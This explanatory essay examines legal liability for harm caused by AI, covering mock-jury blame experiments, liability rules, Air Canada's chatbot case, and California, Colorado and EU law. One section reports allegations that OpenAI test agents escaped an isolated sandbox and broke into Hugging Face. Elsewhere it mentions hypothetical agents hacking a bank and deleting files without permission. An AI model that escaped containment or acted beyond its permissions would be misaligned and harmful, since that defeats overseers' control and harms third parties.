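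Some participants would also have changed their minds if asked to divide the fault again with the AI still included. They saw their earlier answers at each stage, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain the changes, but second thoughts might.

In roughly a quarter of the divisions, neither the victim nor the user received noticeably more blame, even on the absolute measure, so the deployer took on most or all of the AI's share. Some of these participants may have had the company in mind from the start. Others may have reasoned like the participant who wrote that if nobody can hold a machine accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". But for most participants who blamed the AI, its share was not just blame meant for the maker.

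Courts sometimes have to leave a person out when dividing fault, too. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a jury should not allocate fault to an out-of-state doctor over whom the state's courts had no jurisdiction, but that such a person may still have to contribute to the damages. An AI system has no money to contribute, so its share of the damages falls on others, possibly including the victim.

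### Testing the Path Model

Under the Path Model, people have no obvious reason to judge the others differently when the AI is removed from the verdict form, because removing it does not change what anyone did, intended or could have prevented. Juror C's second division of blame is hard to reconcile with this.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the model more directly by asking four questions about the victim, the user and the deployer, covering cause, intention, obligation and capacity. They then ranked each party from 0 to 4:

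- 0: did not cause the harm
- 1: caused it unintentionally, with neither the obligation nor the capacity to prevent it
- 2: caused it unintentionally, with either the obligation or the capacity
- 3: caused it unintentionally, with both
- 4: caused it intentionally

They predicted that a higher-ranked party would get at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one, that parties of equal rank would get shares within 10 points of each other, and that parties who had not caused the harm would get little or none. All three predictions held in only about 45% of divisions. The first and third both held in nearly 80%.

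Dropping a prediction can only improve the fit, so the researchers also compared pairs of parties who had both caused the harm unintentionally. In the second stage, the higher-ranked party got at least as much fault in 84.0% of pairs, compared with 57.6% when the researchers randomly shuffled each participant's percentages among the parties. When two parties had identical answers to the four questions, their shares of fault differed by 10 points or less in only 37.3% of pairs, not far above the 26.9% from shuffling.

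The answers to the model's questions therefore predict quite well who gets more blame, but not how much more, partly because they can only be yes or no. In the manuscript story, both the editor and the company should have prevented the leak and could have done so, but a juror may still think that the editor, whose friend had trusted him with the novel, behaved much worse.

The test was also an easy one for the model to pass, because participants answered the four questions from one-line descriptions that largely gave the answers away, such as a statement that the company could easily have made GenAIZ ask before deleting files. The results show that people use such beliefs when dividing fault, but not that they would have thought of the same questions without help. Nobody answered the questions about GenAIZ itself, so it is unclear whether those who blamed it thought it could have prevented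 the harm.

### When a percentage point decides who pays

Legal rules turn a jury's percentages into payments in different ways. Some rules concern how the victim's own fault affects compensation:

- Under comparative negligence, the victim loses compensation in proportion to their own fault. A victim with 25% of the fault can recover up to $75,000 of a $100,000 loss.
- Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing.
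- Under modified comparative negligence, a victim recovers nothing above a certain threshold. The experiment used a version that starts at 50%.

Other rules concern how the defendants share the bill:

- Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share, even if the other has no money.
- Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything owed from any defendant who is at fault, even one with just 1% of the fault.
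- A modified version applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

The table applies some of these rules to the three jurors' second divisions of a $100,000 loss, assuming the deployer can pay and the user has no money.

| Rules | Juror A | Juror B | Juror C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence and proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence and joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
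| Comparative negligence and joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Contributory negligence and proportionate liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a 51% threshold, Juror B could nearly double the victim's compensation by moving four points from the user to the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues call such thresholds "liability cliffs". They expected some jurors to change their findings in the victim's favour after learning about a cliff. In the third stage, about a third of the divisions came after instruction in comparative negligence and proportionate liability only. The rest came after instruction that replaced one of these two rules with a rule that had a cliff.

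Learning about a cliff made participants an average of 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side that favoured the victim (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules with cliffs had a statistically significant effect on its own. Participants crossed a cliff in 10 of 258 divisions, nine times in the victim's favour. When they had not learned about a cliff, they crossed its threshold in 3 of 131 divisions.

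None of the participants who crossed a threshold and explained why mentioned the money. One reduced a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to keep his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that the company had assured the editor his data would be safe, although the story mentions no such assurance.

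Fault cutoffs for compensation may affect real juries more than this. In *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998) showed 489 students a four-hour video of a trial and had them deliberate in 84 juries. A teenager had suffered severe brain damage when a pizza company's truck hit her car. Juries that knew she would get nothing if she was at least 51% at fault assigned the defendants 44.0% of the fault on average, compared with 34.4% for juries that did not know (p = 0.03, two-tailed). The increase was entirely in the pizza company's share, and the share assigned to the other defendant, the state of Indiana, was slightly lower.

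*Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) found similar behaviour in nearly 1,000 real lawsuits. In states where victims got no compensation once their share of the fault reached about 50%, juries were less likely to put that share above 50% and more likely to put it at exactly 50% or slightly below. Lawsuits differ between states in other ways, so this evidence is weaker on its own, but it is consistent with the students' verdicts.

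The design of the AI experiment may explain its smaller effect. Its participants had already divided the fault twice and could see their previous answers, so they could favour the victim only by visibly changing their minds. By contrast, Leibman and colleagues' juries knew the rule before they agreed on any percentages, and about 38% of those jurors admitted that it had influenced them to give the defendants more fault. Many of the AI experiment's participants had also chosen divisions too far from a compensation threshold for a small change to cross it. Under contributory negligence, the researchers expected participants to be tempted to change their answers if they had given the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, but only 23% of divisions fell in that range.

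Deliberation could also matter, since a group might talk a member out of an unusual division of blame or into a sympathetic one. Participants in the AI experiment worked alone, so the experiment cannot show whether a jury would correct one member's leakage or spread it to the others.

### The case for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties who unintentionally cause harm by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care. They argue that users usually have less money than AI companies, so when the AI's share of the fault shifts to the user, the victim may never collect that share. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect it from the deployer. They also argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault for an innocent deployer just so the victim gets paid.

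The evidence for the second argument is fairly good. Participants who learned about joint and several liability read the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, in which the company had not contributed to the harm. In 58 of their second divisions of fault, they gave the company none. After learning that even a 1% share could make the company pay all the damages, they changed only two of those 58. In one of the two, the participant raised the company's share to 10% and suggested that the company could have trained GenAIZ to ask about medical conditions in several ways.

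But the stories made the company's innocence unusually clear. Jurors who would not blame an innocent company might still exaggerate the fault of a careless one. The researchers tested the 51% threshold on stories where the company was partly at fault, and the estimated effect was 6.8 percentage points in the victim's favour. This was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends to 14.9 percentage points.

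The strength of the first argument depends on how one measures leakage. The user gained blame in 48 of 97 divisions on the absolute measure, but in only 16 of 95 on the proportional one. The argument's strength also depends on how often users cannot pay, which the experiment did not examine.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 divisions on the absolute measure. It would help only partly in the 17 where both the victim and the user gained blame. Juror C's division shows why. If the user has no money, joint and several liability raises the victim's compensation from $30,000 to $75,000, but Juror A's division would have given him $90,000. The $15,000 difference comes from the extra fault that Juror C assigned to the victim, and no rule for dividing damages among defendants can recover it.

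The proposal would also fail if a juror assigned the deployer no fault at all. A juror who thinks only the AI and its user did wrong may assign all the fault to the user when the AI can't be blamed, and the victim could then collect nothing from the company. In other cases, the proposal might make the company pay too much. A company with 1% of the fault could have to pay for a user's 99%, even if the juror would never have assigned any of that 99% to the AI. The researchers concede that this could be a heavy burden on small AI companies, but expect stronger incentives for safety to justify it. Their experiment provides no evidence about either effect.

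A more direct remedy would be to let jurors assign the AI a share of the fault and then have the court add that share to the deployer's. Courts already do this with employees and employers. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total met the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

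In the leaked manuscript case, all three jurors originally divided the fault the same way, and this approach would turn that division into Juror A's: 10% for the victim, 55% for the deployer and 35% for the user. It would prevent leakage to the victim and the user, but only by deciding in advance that the AI's fault belongs to its deployer. Jurors might also give the AI a different share if they knew the company would have to pay for it, and this experiment didn't test that rule.

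## Liability rules that decide who pays

Lawmakers and courts can decide who pays for the harm an AI system does even if jurors never agree on whether the system can be at fault. Recent laws in California, Colorado and the European Union (EU) do not hold the AI system itself liable, but they differ in how much an injured person must prove and how much the maker's foresight matters.

### An airline and its chatbot

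Companies had trouble blaming their machines even before these laws. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a discounted fare for bereaved passengers. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights, and it suggested he could apply for the discount retroactively. Airline employees later told him he could not.

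Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* quotes the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". He noted that the airline had not explained why it should escape liability, and he treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website.

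Moffatt won under a fault rule called negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement through its chatbot, and that he had relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers could make these findings without considering whether a chatbot has a mind.

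The Air Canada decision concerned the company that deployed the chatbot, so it does not settle what the maker of a faulty chatbot owes. As a small-claims decision, it also does not bind other courts. Air Canada's chatbot had only given a wrong answer. The airline's excuse that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions could sound more plausible coming from a company whose AI agent had hacked a bank on its own initiative.

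### The defence that California removed

California has since barred that excuse through *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as Assembly Bill 316. The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 and became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

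The section applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In Carro and Lagnado's story about the hacked bank, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, but the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the hacking, or that Henry should not have gone shopping while the AI was running.

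A machine's autonomy can lead people to conclude that the machine is to blame, or that its maker could not have known what it would do. The second conclusion is close to Matthias's argument about learning machines. California has barred only the first as a defence, so a juror who thinks the AI acted alone may still excuse the company by deciding that the harm was unforeseeable. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, since the injured person must still prove the rest of the case.

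### Dividing fault in Colorado

Colorado's law concerns discrimination. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care.

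The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets a person sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws when such a system materially influenced the decision. The act then divides fault "among deployers and developers based on their relative fault". It gives courts no new grounds for assigning a share to the person who suffered discrimination, so blame should be less likely to shift to victims here than in the mock-jury experiment.

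Suppose a developer sells a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and the program ranks women lower. If an employer uses it to hire warehouse workers, both companies may be at fault. If the employer uses it to choose senior managers, the developer is not liable under the act unless it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for that use. Developers must give companies that deploy their systems documentation of each system's intended uses, the kinds of data it learned from and its known limitations.

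This gives some support to the engineers who told interviewers that clients were responsible for how their products were used. A developer can limit its liability by describing narrow uses, though its salespeople can undo this by promising more. A contract usually cannot make the employer cover damages for the developer's own discriminatory conduct, because the act voids such clauses. Companies also cannot defend themselves by saying that a machine was involved.

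The act adds no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows, so a rejected applicant might collect only the developer's share if the employer was bankrupt. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes making careless AI companies jointly and severally liable.

### Europe's rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does not require injured people to prove that a maker was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. The original text said "after 9 December", while the older directive covered only products sold before that date, so neither covered a product first sold on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the wording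 to "after 8 December".

The directive defines software as a product, and under its recitals (the introductory paragraphs explaining its purpose), providers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

In the recitals, the European Union also addresses machines that learn, explaining that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias could accept this and keep his argument, which was about responsibility rather than compensation.

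A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company knew. Member states may keep or introduce some exceptions to this defence.

The directive does not cover many of the harms in this field. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination do not qualify by themselves, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt or the rejected job applicant in Lima and colleagues' experiment. Of the four lawsuits in the mock-jury experiment, only the one over the weight-loss plan involved a type of damage the directive covers, and the AI's diet in that case was safe.

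### One poisoning under two rules

Suppose a woman photographs a mushroom at dusk with an app that identifies edible species. The mushroom is poisonous, but the app classifies it as edible. She eats it, falls ill and loses €20,000. The company had tested the app on thousands of photographs taken in daylight but none at dusk. Testing and retraining it for poor light would have cost €200,000 and prevented three such poisonings on average.

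Under a fault rule, the woman must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L.

With several possible victims, P × L becomes the total expected loss, here 3 × €20,000 = €60,000. The precaution would have cost €200,000, so by this test the company was not negligent and the woman receives nothing. Courts do not always apply such a formula, and a court might still find the company careless for not telling users to avoid photographs taken at dusk.

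Under the directive, the court would decide whether the app was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. It could well decide that an app for choosing edible mushrooms should not recommend poisonous ones in ordinary evening light. The cost of better testing would not in itself be a defence. A warning might not protect the company from liability either, because under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

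The table shows how the result would change with the facts, assuming that the court finds the app defective.

| Facts | Fault rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| As described | €0 | €20,000 |
| Better testing would have cost only €40,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| The app learned the error from users' photographs after its release | €0 if the company could not have foreseen it | €20,000 |
| Nobody could have discovered the error with existing knowledge | €0 | €0, unless national law excludes this defence |
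| The woman was 25% at fault for not checking the mushroom | €0 | As little as €15,000 |

If a friend had also assured the woman that the mushroom was safe, the friend's mistake would not reduce what the company owed her under the directive, but finding her partly to blame still could.

A better argument for the company might be that its app merely supplied information. The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so an e-book containing the same mistake would not be covered. The woman would answer that the software malfunctioned when it misread her photograph. Courts will probably face the same argument about chatbots, where it is harder to separate the software from the text it produces.

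American plaintiffs often sue under both negligence and strict liability. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that its claims included both.

### Where ordinary expectations still matter

Even without a fault requirement, a judge must decide how safe an AI system should be. The EU test calls for an objective analysis of what "the public at large is entitled to expect". A chatbot's mistake would not be a defect just because people wrongly believed that chatbots never made mistakes, and companies could not lower the standard just by teaching everyone to expect little. But most judges who apply the test know no more about machine learning than other educated people do.

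American courts use two main tests for defects in a product's design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, often by considering whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. States differ in which test they use, and parties can dispute whether particular software counts as a product.

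California uses both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), its supreme court reserved the first for cases in which everyday experience is enough to judge the design. Ordinary consumers know, for example, that a car should not explode at a traffic light. Experts generally may not testify about what ordinary consumers expect in such a case. When the design is too technical for everyday experience, the jury must weigh its risks and benefits, usually with experts' help.

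The first test might suit the mushroom app case, since anyone can see that the app should not recommend a poisonous mushroom. A case about an AI agent that escapes from a testing environment would almost certainly need the second test. A juror would have to learn which safeguards existed, what they cost and whether they would have worked.

Technical expertise therefore has a different role in each test. An engineer who knows that all image classifiers make errors may find the app's mistake unsurprising, but the consumer-expectations test relies on what an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, her knowledge could help show either that a cheap safeguard would have prevented the poisoning or that no safeguard would have worked.

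Expert testimony is very different from the brief explanations of single outputs that hardly changed how much participants blamed developers in the experiments. An expert witness can spend hours explaining what the developer should have done, and the other side can call an expert who disagrees. Testimony could affect jurors much more than those explanations affected participants, but the experiments didn't measure its effect.

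The EU directive also reduces claimants' need for their own expertise. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect or link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can still try to rebut this presumption. Part of the reason given in the recitals for the presumption is that manufacturers have expert knowledge that injured people lack. The recitals also say that claimants should not have to explain an AI system's characteristics to benefit from it.

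### What OpenAI could have foreseen

California's lawsuit against OpenAI depends heavily on what a maker could foresee. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026. In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing had escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

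The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and "entirely foreseeable", and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new vulnerabilities and might act destructively to finish a task, removed safeguards for testing, and then for several weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

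The complaint also says that the models "do not behave predictably". The attack could still have been foreseeable, because a maker can foresee a type of harm without predicting the exact event. If a court accepted this reasoning, makers would find it much harder to use Matthias's argument as a defence.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The comparison with other laboratories might help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard of care, but it also makes the danger hard to call unforeseeable.

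Bonta is suing under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. The suit could therefore cost OpenAI a lot of money without compensating Hugging Face.

The allegations remain unproven, and much of the evidence about what OpenAI foresaw is in its own records. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. Under the EU directive, a court would presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence it had been required to produce, so a company would have less to gain by withholding it.

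### The wish to punish a machine

Compensation may not satisfy people who blame the AI itself. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review research on the wish to punish AI and warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what victims want and what the law provides. They cite the legal scholar Mulligan's argument that victims cannot choose to get satisfaction from punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

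Few researchers have directly measured whether people want to punish AI systems. In studies led by Lima, separate from the experiments on explanations, participants considered AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But they were largely unwilling to grant AI the assets or independence that would make legal punishment possible. They also doubted that punishing an AI would achieve retribution or deterrence, and saw it mainly as a way to reform the system.

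People may behave more vengefully than these answers suggest. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program divided a shared fund unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the program would get less, even though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. But an unfair split in a game is very different from a death caused by a medical system.

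Some legal scholars have proposed punishments for AI that resemble those for people. Hallevy suggests deletion in place of the death penalty, and work for the public good in place of community service. Abbott and Sarch acknowledge that punishing AI could express condemnation and deter other developers, but conclude that the drawbacks outweigh these benefits. They would instead make a designated person liable for an AI's crimes. Bryson and colleagues worry that companies would use an AI's legal responsibility to avoid their own.

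Deleting an AI system would also punish its owner, who would lose something valuable. If the owner kept a copy, deletion would punish nobody. Ungless and colleagues cite evidence that people do not see being turned off as inherently harmful to a machine, so victims might not find deletion satisfying.

Ungless and colleagues present no new data, and nobody knows how large the satisfaction gap is. If most people want a harmful system reformed, as Lima's participants suggested, a court might satisfy them by ordering the developer to train or test it differently, without treating the AI as a defendant.

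Questions about punishment also complicate the research on blame. Waytz and colleagues measured blame for a self-driving car's crash partly by asking whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed". A participant might agree that a dangerous car should be destroyed without blaming it, just as people scrap a car with faulty brakes.

### A distraction or a signal

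Critics see blaming machines as a distraction that can protect companies. Ungless and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when companies or individuals use algorithms to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for, and give Air Canada as an example. They also quote the philosopher Goetze, who describes blame without a responsible subject as "merely shouting into the void".

The opposing view is that such blame can reveal where a system failed. The title of Killoran and Park's article, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, is consistent with that view. The mock juror who blamed GenAIZ for deleting files without permission had noticed a real design fault, and dismissing that juror as confused about machines would mean overlooking it. The company could fix the fault by making the program ask first.

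How much people blame an AI is a much less reliable guide than the reasons they give. Joo's participants blamed an AI more when it had a name, a dog and a love of Star Wars, although it had done nothing worse. Dawtry and Callan found that just calling a machine an autonomous robot slightly increased blame. An engineer who ranked faulty systems by public anger might therefore repair the one that seems most human first.

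Blaming machines protects companies more in some settings than in others. In a California court, a company can no longer argue in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. Outside court, it can still publicly blame a complex algorithm, as Stanford's medical leaders did over their vaccine list. Even there, the experiments that rated blame for machine and maker on separate scales give little sign that blaming a machine more makes people blame its maker less, and blame leakage in jury trials is the greater danger.

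### Changing what people see

Some proposed remedies are meant to change whom people blame, not who must pay. They include telling jurors that an AI cannot be at fault, limiting humanlike design, and naming the responsible company where users will see it.

Researchers have tested the first instruction most directly. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, participants who had blamed the AI often moved some of its share to the victim or the user after receiving it. The experiment did not test a more specific instruction, such as telling jurors to treat the AI's conduct as the deployer's own. That instruction would address this shift more directly, but a court could give it only if the law made the deployer responsible for what the AI did.

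Joo's experiments indirectly test limits on humanlike design. Participants rated blame for the program and its company on separate scales. They blamed the plain program less than the humanlike chatbot Tay, but they did not blame its company more. Banning names and personalities might therefore reduce blame for machines without increasing blame for their makers. Such limits may have better justifications, such as preventing users from trusting a chatbot too much.

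None of the experiments described so far tested an interface label that names the responsible company. Petersen and Almor came closest. They told some students that a company had created Dr. A.I., and this did not raise the company's average responsibility rating. But all the students had to rate the company, which would have reminded them that it existed. A label might matter more to a user who has never considered who runs a chatbot.

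Colorado will soon require something similar outside the laboratory. From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell consumers when they are dealing with a covered system, and must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days of a decision against the consumer. This notice could remind people that a company chose to use the system, or it could lead rejected applicants to blame the system instead.

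Under the EU directive, a business that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it counts as a manufacturer, whether or not users notice the name. A hospital that sold another firm's diagnostic app under its own brand could therefore have to compensate a patient injured by a defect in software the hospital had not written.
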